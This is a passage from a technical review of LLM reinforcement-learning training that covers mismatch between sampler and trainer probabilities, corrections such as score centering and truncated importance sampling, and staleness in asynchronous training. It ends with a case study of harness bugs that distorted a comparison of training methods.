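A run can collapse for many reasons, such as a faulty grader or a poor learning rate. To isolate the effect of rounding, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026) introduces VeXact, a sampler whose log-probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. VeXact uses the trainer's model code and kernels. The kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they split and add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

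The first experiments used REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping to hide the effect of the gap, to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. The researchers ran the training once with vLLM and once with VeXact, testing the model every 20 steps on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. They then trained a dense model, Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with four updates per batch.

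| Run | With vLLM | With VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, training reward | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | Reached 0.753 |
| Mixture-of-experts, validation reward | Fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 | Reached 0.534 |
| Dense GRPO with recomputation, training reward | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, then to almost 0 after step 1,665 | Stayed around 0.93 |
| Dense GRPO with bypass, training reward | Fell to about 0.4 | Stayed around 0.93 |

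A dense model trained with REINFORCE was also less stable with vLLM. The GRPO result held for two more random seeds, another dataset and a small Llama model. The mixture-of-experts comparison used only one pair of runs, but the drop is far larger than the usual variation between runs. Because only the sampler changed, the drop is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin a run. All the experiments were on mathematics.

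### Recomputation and bypass

The old policy's probability in the PPO and GRPO ratio can come from either engine. With recomputation, the trainer scores the rollout again before the first update. With bypass, it uses the log-probabilities that the sampler recorded:

$$\rho_t^{\text{recomp}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad \rho_t^{\text{bypass}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{samp}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

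Suppose the sampler gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40 and the trainer gives it 0.50. With recomputation, the ratio before any update is 0.50/0.50, or 1, which hides the mismatch. But the sampler writes "Paris" in only 40 percent of its answers, while the policy being trained would write it in 50 percent. "Paris" therefore has too little influence on the update, and the formula doesn't correct for that. In the GRPO run, VeXact's developers found that this distorted the loss differently for tokens with positive and negative advantages, so the errors didn't average out.

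With bypass, the ratio is 0.50/0.40, or 1.25, which correctly adjusts for how often the sampler wrote "Paris". But PPO clips this ratio as if the policy had already changed by that much. Because 1.25 is above the usual limit of 1.2, the token contributes nothing to the policy gradient if its advantage is positive.

VeXact's developers suggest that bypass also lets an update exploit the trainer's rounding errors without improving what the sampler writes, because the trainer computes its gradient from its own probabilities. To test this, they checked whether each update moved token probabilities in the direction the tokens' advantages required. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics problems, 17.3 percent of tokens moved the wrong way with vLLM and none did with VeXact. The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so raising one token's probability normally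 changes others. The test supports the explanation but doesn't show that this effect caused the later decline.

### Why the usual KL readings stayed flat

During the first 700 steps of the recomputation run, the reward was already falling while both standard KL estimates, K1 and K3, stayed close to their values in the VeXact run. Those estimates compared the current policy with the old policy as the trainer computed it. They didn't use the sampler's probabilities, so they couldn't detect a disagreement with the sampler. With bypass, both estimates rose noticeably.

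A developer who uses recomputation therefore has to log $\delta_t$ separately. The average alone isn't enough, because VeXact's developers often saw single tokens with gaps near 1.0 in batches with a small average gap. *AReaL-TIK* (2026) notes that the intended gap before the first update is 0 in synchronous training.

### How a constant error can grow

Rounding errors are tiny compared with the mismatch in supervised fine-tuning, which often uses text from an entirely different model without collapsing. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference by splitting the average update at one position into two parts. Let $s$ be the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the sampled token, $R$ the reward or advantage, and $q$ the sampler's distribution. Then

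$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\text{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The first part should be zero, because the average of $s$ is zero when the trainer and sampler agree. When they disagree, the first part pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's wherever the expected reward is positive. The second part depends on which tokens led to higher rewards.

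Suppose rounding always raises the log-odds of one token by 0.4 in the sampler, and every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives the token a probability of 0.50 and the sampler gives it 0.60. If training moves the trainer to 0.60, the sampler receives the new weights, adds the same error again and gives 0.69. After another round, it gives 0.77. With a fixed teacher, as in fine-tuning, the trainer's probability would have stopped at 0.60.

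GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which weakens the drift but doesn't remove it. Partway through an answer, the expected advantage is still positive if the answer is going well and negative if it already contains a mistake.

Marek and Ryabinin tested whether a constant error is enough to cause collapse by adding the same random offset to the sampler's weights throughout training. Larger offsets caused earlier collapse, with one variant of PPO failing at about steps 160, 80 and 20 as the offset grew. Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average of $s$ under the sampler from each token's gradient. It needs the sampler's log-probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position and added less than 1 percent to the running time.

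They then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with increasingly coarse samplers. With an FP8 sampler, even uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps and reached 58 percent accuracy. When they also reduced the precision of the sampler's stored context to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 percent and truncated importance sampling 51 percent. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30 percent, truncated importance sampling 12 percent, and every other method less than 5 percent.

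FP8 did more harm in Li and colleagues' experiments, which trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. Accuracy was 46.5 percent with a BF16 sampler and 26.4 percent with an uncorrected FP8 sampler. Score centering restored accuracy to 46.5 percent. The two teams used different models, tasks and training settings, so no single level of precision is safe for every run.

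### Truncated importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each token the kind of weight that Ackermann and colleagues used for preference pairs. The weight is $k_t=e^{\delta_t}$, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. Truncated importance sampling caps this weight at a constant $C$, often 2, and multiplies it by the ordinary PPO loss for the token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TIS}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(k_t,\,C)\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}\big(\rho_t^{\text{recomp}},A_t\big)$$

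| Sampler's probability | Trainer's probability | $k_t$ | Weight with $C=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the weight corrects for the sampler generating the token too rarely. Unlike bypass, the method keeps this correction outside PPO's clipping, so a difference between the engines' probabilities doesn't count as a change in the policy.

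Without the cap, the correction would be right on average but far too noisy. In a mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues trained, tokens with weights above 1 accounted for 99.96 percent of the variance in the weights. The cap limits this noise but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

The same cap is not equally strict for every token. Write $p_t$ for the trainer's probability and $\varepsilon_t$ for the difference in log-odds between the trainer and the sampler. Then

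$$k_t-1=(1-p_t)\,(e^{\varepsilon_t}-1)$$

The same difference in log-odds therefore changes the weight a lot for an unlikely token and hardly at all for a near-certain one. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of $\varepsilon_t$ barely depends on $p_t$, so they use a cap of $1+2.3(1-p_t)$. The cap is 3.07 for a token with probability 0.10 and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over three seeds, for three mixture-of-experts models trained on GSM8K. Masking gives zero weight to tokens whose $k_t$ falls outside a fixed range.

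| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Weight without a cap | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masking | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that depends on $p_t$ | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| FP16 in both engines | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |

The new cap did best on all three models, but it beat masking by less than one point on each. A badly chosen fixed cap can be much worse than none. With a cap of 1.13, the first model's average fell to 8.9, well below its score before training.

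### Rejecting whole answers

Another option is to discard an answer when the total gap across its tokens exceeds a threshold. VeXact's developers used their exact engine to judge several versions of this method. Rejecting answers by the gap between the engines worked better than rejecting them by the PPO ratio, which also includes the policy's intended changes. The best version combined rejection with a token cap of 2, and its reward curve closely followed that of the VeXact run.

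Rejection wastes the computing time spent on the discarded answers, which may have contained useful examples. Long answers also exceed a threshold on a sum more easily, so rejection could remove long solutions from training unnoticed. Without an exact engine for comparison, developers have to choose the threshold by trial and error.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, masking whole answers raised the first model's average only from 31.0 to 31.2. That method used no token cap, so the result doesn't contradict the VeXact comparison.

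### Reducing the gap itself

Routing replay prevents the trainer and sampler from using different experts for the same token. The sampler records which experts processed each token, and the trainer sends the token to the same ones. According to *Miles v0.1*, the record for a 32,000-token rollout takes about 60 megabytes in a model with 60 layers and eight experts per token. *Miles v0.1* makes replay optional and leaves it off in its largest demonstration, an asynchronous run. The paper predicts a limited benefit there because such runs have other sources of mismatch.

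Replay can't remove rounding differences within the experts. Yu and colleagues didn't include replay in their comparison, and Marek and Ryabinin trained without it, so neither experiment shows how much of the damage it would prevent.

More precise number formats reduce rounding errors. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 is eight times more precise and has a much smaller range. In the table above, FP16 improved accuracy by at most 0.3 points over no correction. Some developers compute only the last layer in 32 bits. *Avalon-M1* (2026) combines this with routing replay and uses a single engine and one copy of the weights for sampling and training. The probabilities still differ slightly because sampling and training use different kernels.

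If the sampler has to use a low-precision format, the trainer can round its numbers in the same way. *Miles v0.1* does this for several 8-bit and 4-bit formats. It reports much faster generation and reward curves close to those of BF16, but still classes the newer formats as beta.

Bitwise-identical engines such as VeXact remove the numerical gap, but they are slower because batch-invariant kernels can't adapt their work to the batch size. Marek and Ryabinin add that these kernels take a lot of engineering. VeXact's developers call its throughput reasonable but don't report how much slower it is than vLLM. *Detent* (November 2026) describes a way to choose among batch-invariant kernels that is meant to bring generation close to normal speed. If that holds for large models, exact engines could become a default instead of a diagnostic tool.

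### The learning-rate explanation

Zhang, Li and colleagues argued in *Beyond Precision* (February 2026) that the mismatch is an optimisation problem rather than a fixed numerical error. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Accuracy collapsed around step 300, as the gap between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities grew sharply. At $10^{-7}$, the gap stayed small for much longer, then surged around step 1,500.

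They suggest that noisy updates move the weights into regions where small rounding errors have large effects. To explain why smaller steps help, they derive a lower limit on the expected improvement from one update. Leaving out minor terms, it is

$$\eta\,\|\nabla J\|^2+\eta\,\langle\nabla J,b\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(\text{Var}+\|b\|^2\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ is the systematic error in the gradient, Var is its random noise, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. Halving $\eta$ halves both the progress in the first term and the middle term, but divides the noise penalty in the last term by four. A smaller learning rate therefore reduces noise relative to progress, but not a persistent error such as drift.

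Their schedule uses answer length as a warning. In both models they tested, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. They also prove that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length raises that limit ninefold. The schedule waits 1.8 times as many steps as the jump took to appear, then halves the learning rate, and keeps halving it at the same interval until it is a tenth of its original value.

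This stabilised both the four-billion-parameter model and an eight-billion-parameter one. But halving every 250 steps instead of every 204 only delayed the smaller model's collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from just these two models, so it may not suit others.

Switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse, and the run failed much as the BF16 run had, but adding the schedule did prevent it. Of the importance-sampling methods tested, only the token-level cap prevented collapse, and adding the schedule to it improved accuracy further.

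### What would separate the two explanations

A lower learning rate can prevent a collapse even when the mismatch causes it. In the drift example, smaller updates would move the trainer more slowly towards the sampler's error. So the schedule's success doesn't show that the mismatch is only a symptom. Zhang and colleagues have no run with an exact engine, which would show whether the model collapses without any mismatch.

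VeXact makes that comparison in other settings, where removing the gap was enough to keep training stable. Marek and Ryabinin's fixed offset also caused collapse, although the offset couldn't grow during training. These results make the mismatch the better-supported cause, with the learning rate affecting how fast the damage builds up.

It is less clear whether the rounding gap itself grows during training. Li and colleagues separated it from the effect of out-of-date weights by having the trainer score each token with the sampler's weights. It stayed near 0.02 per token throughout. This counts against growth, but their runs used small models and lasted only 40 steps, while Zhang and colleagues saw the escalation around step 300.

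Part of that increase could come from how Zhang and colleagues define their measure. It uses the difference in log-probability for a whole answer, without dividing by length, so it can rise when answers get longer even if the gap per token stays the same. Longer answers can't easily explain the sharp rise at step 300, however, because the jump in length came about 200 steps earlier.

The most direct test would repeat the experiment with an exact engine and with vLLM, each with a constant and a falling learning rate, over several seeds and a few thousand steps. If training with the exact engine stays stable at the constant rate, the falling learning rate compensates for the mismatch. If training collapses at about the same step as with vLLM, the cause is in the optimisation, and removing the mismatch would not prevent the collapse. A later collapse would mean that both contribute.

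Another test would take less compute because it needs no new training. Developers could take checkpoints from before and during a collapse and score the same texts with each checkpoint in both engines. If the gap per token between the engines grows across checkpoints, the weights have become more sensitive to rounding, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. If it stays constant, the growth in their measure came from changes in what the model was writing.

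## Sampling from out-of-date weights

In many large runs, the trainer keeps updating the policy while the sampler is still generating answers, so the two hold different weights. Researchers call this delay staleness or policy lag and measure it in policy updates.

### Why large runs accept old weights

In a synchronous run, the sampler and trainer alternate, so the trainer can't start until the longest answer in the batch is finished. If most answers take one minute and one takes ten, most of the hardware is idle for nine minutes. Adding processors doesn't help much, because each one then generates too few answers at once to work efficiently.

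*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs generation and training on separate groups of processors, with three quarters of the processors generating. These start new answers without waiting for the rest of a batch, and the trainer makes an update whenever it has collected enough answers. Sending new weights to the sampler takes time, so a system may also refresh the sampler only once every several updates.

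When new weights arrive in the middle of an answer, AReaL interrupts generation, recomputes the stored intermediate results for the text so far and continues with the new weights, so one answer can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The scheduler in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead lets each generator finish its current small batch before loading new weights. This avoids both the recomputation and the mixed versions, but the end of a long answer then comes from older weights.

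### The age of one batch

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide an answer's age into the part that builds up during generation and the part that builds up while the finished answer waits. Let $v_t$ be the version of the weights that generated token $t$, $c$ the trainer's version when the answer was complete, and $j$ the version that trains on it. The average age of the answer's $T$ tokens is

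$$\bar k=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{waiting}}$$

Suppose the trainer, at version 106, uses a batch containing a 10,000-token answer. The sampler wrote the first 6,000 tokens with version 100 and the rest with version 102. The trainer had reached version 103 when the sampler finished the answer, which then waited in a pool for three more updates. The answer's generation age is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and its waiting age is 3, for a total of 5.2. A short answer in the same batch, written entirely with version 105, has an age of 1.

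The time answers spend waiting to be used is often avoidable. If the sampler produces answers faster than the trainer uses them, the pool of waiting answers grows without speeding up training, and each update makes every answer in the pool one update older.

AReaL limits age by controlling when new answers may start. If $N$ counts the answers started so far, $B$ is the batch size, $i$ is the trainer's version and $\eta$ is the permitted delay, it requires

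$$\Big\lfloor\frac{N-1}{B}\Big\rfloor\le i+\eta$$

If each batch has 512 answers, the trainer is at version 10 and the permitted delay is 4, the system can have started at most 15 × 512 = 7,680 answers since the run began. The rule limits the amount of unfinished work, so a very slow answer could still be older than intended. AReaL reduces this risk by training on the oldest finished answers first.

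### Three gaps in one log-ratio

Staleness, drift from the reference policy and the numerical gap between the trainer and the sampler all appear as differences between log-probabilities. Suppose the current policy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and the reference policy gives it 0.30. With the old weights that generated the answer, the trainer gives it 0.50 and the sampler gives it 0.45.

| Gap | Log-ratio | How it changes |
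|---|---|---|
| Drift from the reference | log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 | Usually grows as the policy learns |
| Policy lag, $\ell_t$ | log(0.60/0.50) = 0.18 | Tends to grow with updates and shrink when the sampler gets new weights |
| Numerical gap, $\delta_t$ | log(0.50/0.45) = 0.11 | Present from the first step |

A PPO ratio that divides by the sampler's recorded probability combines the lag and the numerical gap. All three mix if a program also uses the recorded probability to measure drift from the reference:

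$$\log\frac{\pi^{\text{samp}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\ell_t-\delta_t$$

The program would then log 0.41 for this token instead of 0.69.

To separate the gap caused by old weights from the numerical gap, the trainer must compute each token's probability using the sampler's old weights. Li and colleagues, who measured the constant gap of an FP8 sampler, also kept a BF16 sampler on its initial weights for 40 steps. The gap caused by the old weights grew about a hundredfold, while the numerical gap stayed below 0.001 per token.

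The two gaps also need different corrections. Score centering restored full accuracy with the FP8 sampler but reached only 12.2 percent with the out-of-date one, compared with 46.5 percent for on-policy training. Adding importance weights raised the 12.2 percent to 32.0 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop in which the trainer's updates create the lag, the lag biases the next update, and that update can increase the lag further. They therefore propose refreshing the sampler early when the importance weights become too uneven.

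By the time a long rollout arrives, the trainer may have overwritten the old weights needed to separate the gaps. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three exact remedies. The trainer can store old versions of the weights, a separate model can compute the old probabilities, or the system can interrupt generation to compute those probabilities before each update. A moving average of recent weights gives an approximation with less overhead.

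For a 30-billion-parameter model, storing old versions took 76 gigabytes of memory and 150 extra seconds, while the moving average took 15 gigabytes and 34 extra seconds. On one set of simulated customer tasks, the average score was 18.3 percent with whichever recent version was available, 33.4 percent with the moving average and 34.6 percent with the exact probabilities. On telecom support tasks, the three scores were within 0.3 points of each other.

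Old rollouts can also stop the KL penalty from working as intended. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, show that the usual KL-regularised update generally misses the best policy when another policy generated the data. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.5$, the best policy produces the better answer 88 percent of the time. If all rollouts come from the frozen reference without correction, the reward pushes the log-odds of that answer up with a constant strength of 0.25. The penalty pulls them back with a strength of at most 0.11, so the probability of the better answer rises past 88 percent and keeps rising.

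### AReaL's proximal policy

Ordinary PPO uses one old policy both to correct for how the data was sampled and as the centre of the clipping range. AReaL separates these roles. It keeps the sampler's probabilities for the correction and centres the clipping on a proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, which is the trainer's policy just before the current batch:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi^{\text{samp}}_{\text{old}}}\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

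Suppose the sampler gave a good token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer now gives it 0.40. As with bypass, a ratio against the sampler would start at 2, outside the clipping range. AReaL instead starts the ratio at 1 and applies the 2 as a separate weight. Truncated importance sampling has the same structure, but AReaL's formula doesn't cap the weight, which also includes the effect of the lag.

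Fu and colleagues tested the objective with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

| Largest permitted delay, in training steps | Ordinary PPO | Separate proximal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | not applicable |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

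Ordinary PPO did worse at a delay of 4 than at 8 or 16, so individual runs probably vary a lot. But the separate policy did better at every delay and lost little accuracy up to a delay of 8.

### When a few answers dominate the update

Importance weights become more uneven as the policies move apart. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size, where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$:

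$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Eight answers with equal importance weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one weight is 7.3 and the other seven are 0.1 each, the effective sample size is 1.2, so the update is about as noisy as one based on a single answer. In the reported runs, the effective sample size collapsed before the reward did.

Their method, VCPO, multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective share of the batch, relative to its value in on-policy training. In the example, the rate would fall to about 39 percent of normal. VCPO also subtracts a baseline from the rewards to reduce noise in the update. Training with truncated importance sampling on whole answers collapsed at delays of 10 and 12 updates, while training with VCPO stayed stable up to at least 128. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested only dense models, and the speed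 gain had levelled off by a delay of 10.

### How much time the delay saves

Li, Ling and colleagues control the age of answers in the pool by discarding surplus ones. Discarding the oldest would tend to remove long solutions to hard problems. Their method, PACE, therefore gives an answer's generation age less weight if the updated policy still assigns similar probabilities to its opening tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 41.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks with PACE, compared with 36.3 percent for unfiltered asynchronous training and 41.1 percent for synchronous training.

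| System and task | Permitted delay | Synchronous time | Asynchronous time | Accuracy, synchronous and asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL, 1.5B, mathematics | 8 | 41.0 hours | 14.8 hours | 42.0, 42.2 |
| AReaL, 32B, code | 4 | 51.1 hours | 31.1 hours | 61.2, 61.0 |
| VCPO, 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 143.2 GPU-hours | 89.6 GPU-hours | 38.4, 41.9 |
| VCPO, mathematics with tools | 2 | 420.2 GPU-hours | 168.9 GPU-hours | 26.7, 27.8 |
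| PACE, mathematics | 8 | 97.0 seconds per update | 28.2 seconds per update | 41.1, 41.3 |

The delays are not directly comparable, because AReaL counts training steps that each contain several updates, while PACE's setting limits outstanding work. The savings also depend on what the developers compare. AReaL's 1.5-billion-parameter run was 2.8 times as fast as its own synchronous version but 2.3 times as fast as verl, another training system. VCPO's 2.5-fold saving on tool use compares 220 asynchronous steps with 300 synchronous ones, so the saving per step was about 1.8-fold. PACE needed 47 percent less GPU time to match synchronous accuracy, a smaller saving than its time per update suggests.

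### Why the learning rate matters too

A hundred small updates may change the policy less than two large ones, so the age of the weights, counted in updates, isn't enough to predict whether a run is safe. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two Llama models without a special correction for staleness. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

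| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The largest safe learning rate roughly halves when the refresh interval doubles. Halving an unsafe rate may only postpone the collapse, as the first two columns show. Unstable runs often improved at first, so a rising reward doesn't show that a setting is safe. The collapse times are less exact than they look because the measurement could only detect a collapse at a refresh.

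### The *Probe the Harness* comparison

Researchers who propose a method for out-of-date data usually compare it with importance sampling. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes how faults in the surrounding code, or harness, distorted such a comparison. The method under test, SAN, reduces the influence of any token to which the trainer assigns a lower probability than average for that answer. It doesn't use the sampler's probabilities.

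Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K for 100 updates in verl, refreshing the sampler every 64 or 96 updates. Pan also simulated staleness in a single-GPU program that trained on batches from a queue. SAN or one of its variants ended with the best results in both setups. When the sampler was refreshed every 96 updates, the PPO runs reached 73 to 74 percent accuracy and then fell to between 10 and 28 percent, while the SAN⁺ variant ended at 75 to 77 percent. In the queue setup, importance sampling ended with almost no reward.

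Pan then read the launch scripts and logs line by line against the claims in the draft paper and found four faults.

**The wrong policy in the ratio.** The trainer recomputed the old policy's probabilities at the start of each update and took only one step per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1 and clipping never acted. The logged clip fraction was zero, which can look like stable training. Here it was a clue to the fault, because the gap between the sampler and the trainer had grown to between 7 and 9 per token, meaning that the trainer typically gave the sampled tokens less than a thousandth of the sampler's probability. The runs labelled "PPO" were in fact GRPO without any correction for old data. With truncated importance sampling, accuracy ended at 76 to 79 percent.

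Li and colleagues independently saw the same failure. Their PPO runs also clipped against the trainer's policy as it stood before each batch, and ended at 0 percent with an out-of-date sampler. Marek and Ryabinin had found that PPO still works when the sampler is out of date. Li and colleagues attribute the different results to which policy is used in the ratio, though they tested the alternative only as part of their own method.

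**A seed that didn't reach one method.** The launch script stored the data seed in a variable, then overwrote that variable when it switched on importance sampling, so all three importance-sampling runs used the same data order. Nothing looked wrong, because the runs were labelled with different seeds and random sampling still made their results differ (76.3, 77.6 and 77.0 percent). Two reruns with the missing seeds reached 78.5 and 80.8 percent, and the SAN methods' average lead fell to 0.9 points.

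The single-GPU program was meant to train on batches that were 32 updates old. Until the queue was full, it took the oldest batch available, which was always the first one, so the first 33 updates used the same 48 answers. The logged age rose from 0 to 32 as intended, and the reward collapsed only after update 50, well after the repetition had ended. Counting distinct batches exposed the fault, since 100 updates had used only 68. When the queue was filled before training, importance sampling reached 67 to 68 percent on held-out problems. SAN reached 75 to 77 percent, so it still led in this program.

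The draft described two variants of SAN as changing only the level against which the method compares each token, but the code also changed the number that divides the loss. Both variants trained and logged normally. Correcting the description changed no results, but differences between the variants could no longer be credited to the comparison level alone.

The table gives the corrected verl results, with one accuracy for each data order.

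| Method | Refresh every 64 updates | Refresh every 96 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | 74.3, 77.8, 77.7 | 11.4, 28.0, 9.9 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 76.3, 78.5, 80.8 | 76.4, 78.1, 78.5 |
| SAN | 80.5, 80.6, 78.7 | 73.8 (one run) |
| SAN⁺ | 79.1, 79.2, 78.4 | 77.3, 75.2, 77.2 |

### Seven checks

Pan turns the experience into a list of checks:

1. For every method, log the clip fraction and the ratio of the trainer's probabilities to those the sampler recorded.
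2. Print the full configuration that each run used, and compare the order of prompts in the first batches.
3. Log which batch each update uses, as well as its age.
4. Run each loss on one known example, and confirm that its value and gradient match the formula in the paper.
5. Find out where each baseline stops training stably before comparing methods.
6. Report the difference between methods for each seed.
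7. Read the code and logs against every claim in the paper.

The last check found all four faults, but it depends on a patient reader. The first four can run automatically.

### How faults can favour a new method

The two most damaging faults hurt the baselines but barely affected SAN. SAN doesn't read the sampler's probabilities, so a fault in how the trainer uses them can't harm it. Any method that avoids a broken handoff will look more robust than its rivals, even if it learns no better. Readers can't distinguish this from a real advantage by the final accuracies alone.

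Pan writes that such details can reverse a ranking. In the main verl experiments, they turned a clear lead into a tie. Importance sampling had a large lead only in a pair of runs at twice the learning rate, where it reached 83.7 percent and SAN⁺ reached 73.3 percent.

All the corrected results come from one small model and one arithmetic benchmark, with at most three runs per setting. With a refresh every 96 updates, a run of 100 updates refreshes the sampler only once, so nearly all its training data comes from the initial model. A production system that refreshes its sampler every few updates might behave differently. The product of interval and learning rate was also about 60 times the level at which Llama models collapsed in Song and colleagues' experiments, so neither study gives a limit that developers can copy.

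The faults may also matter less for other models. In earlier runs with the faulty queue, importance sampling still reached average rewards of 0.82 on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.57 on a seven-billion-parameter one, close to SAN's 0.86 and 0.62. Those runs used lower learning rates, which may have limited the effect of the faults.
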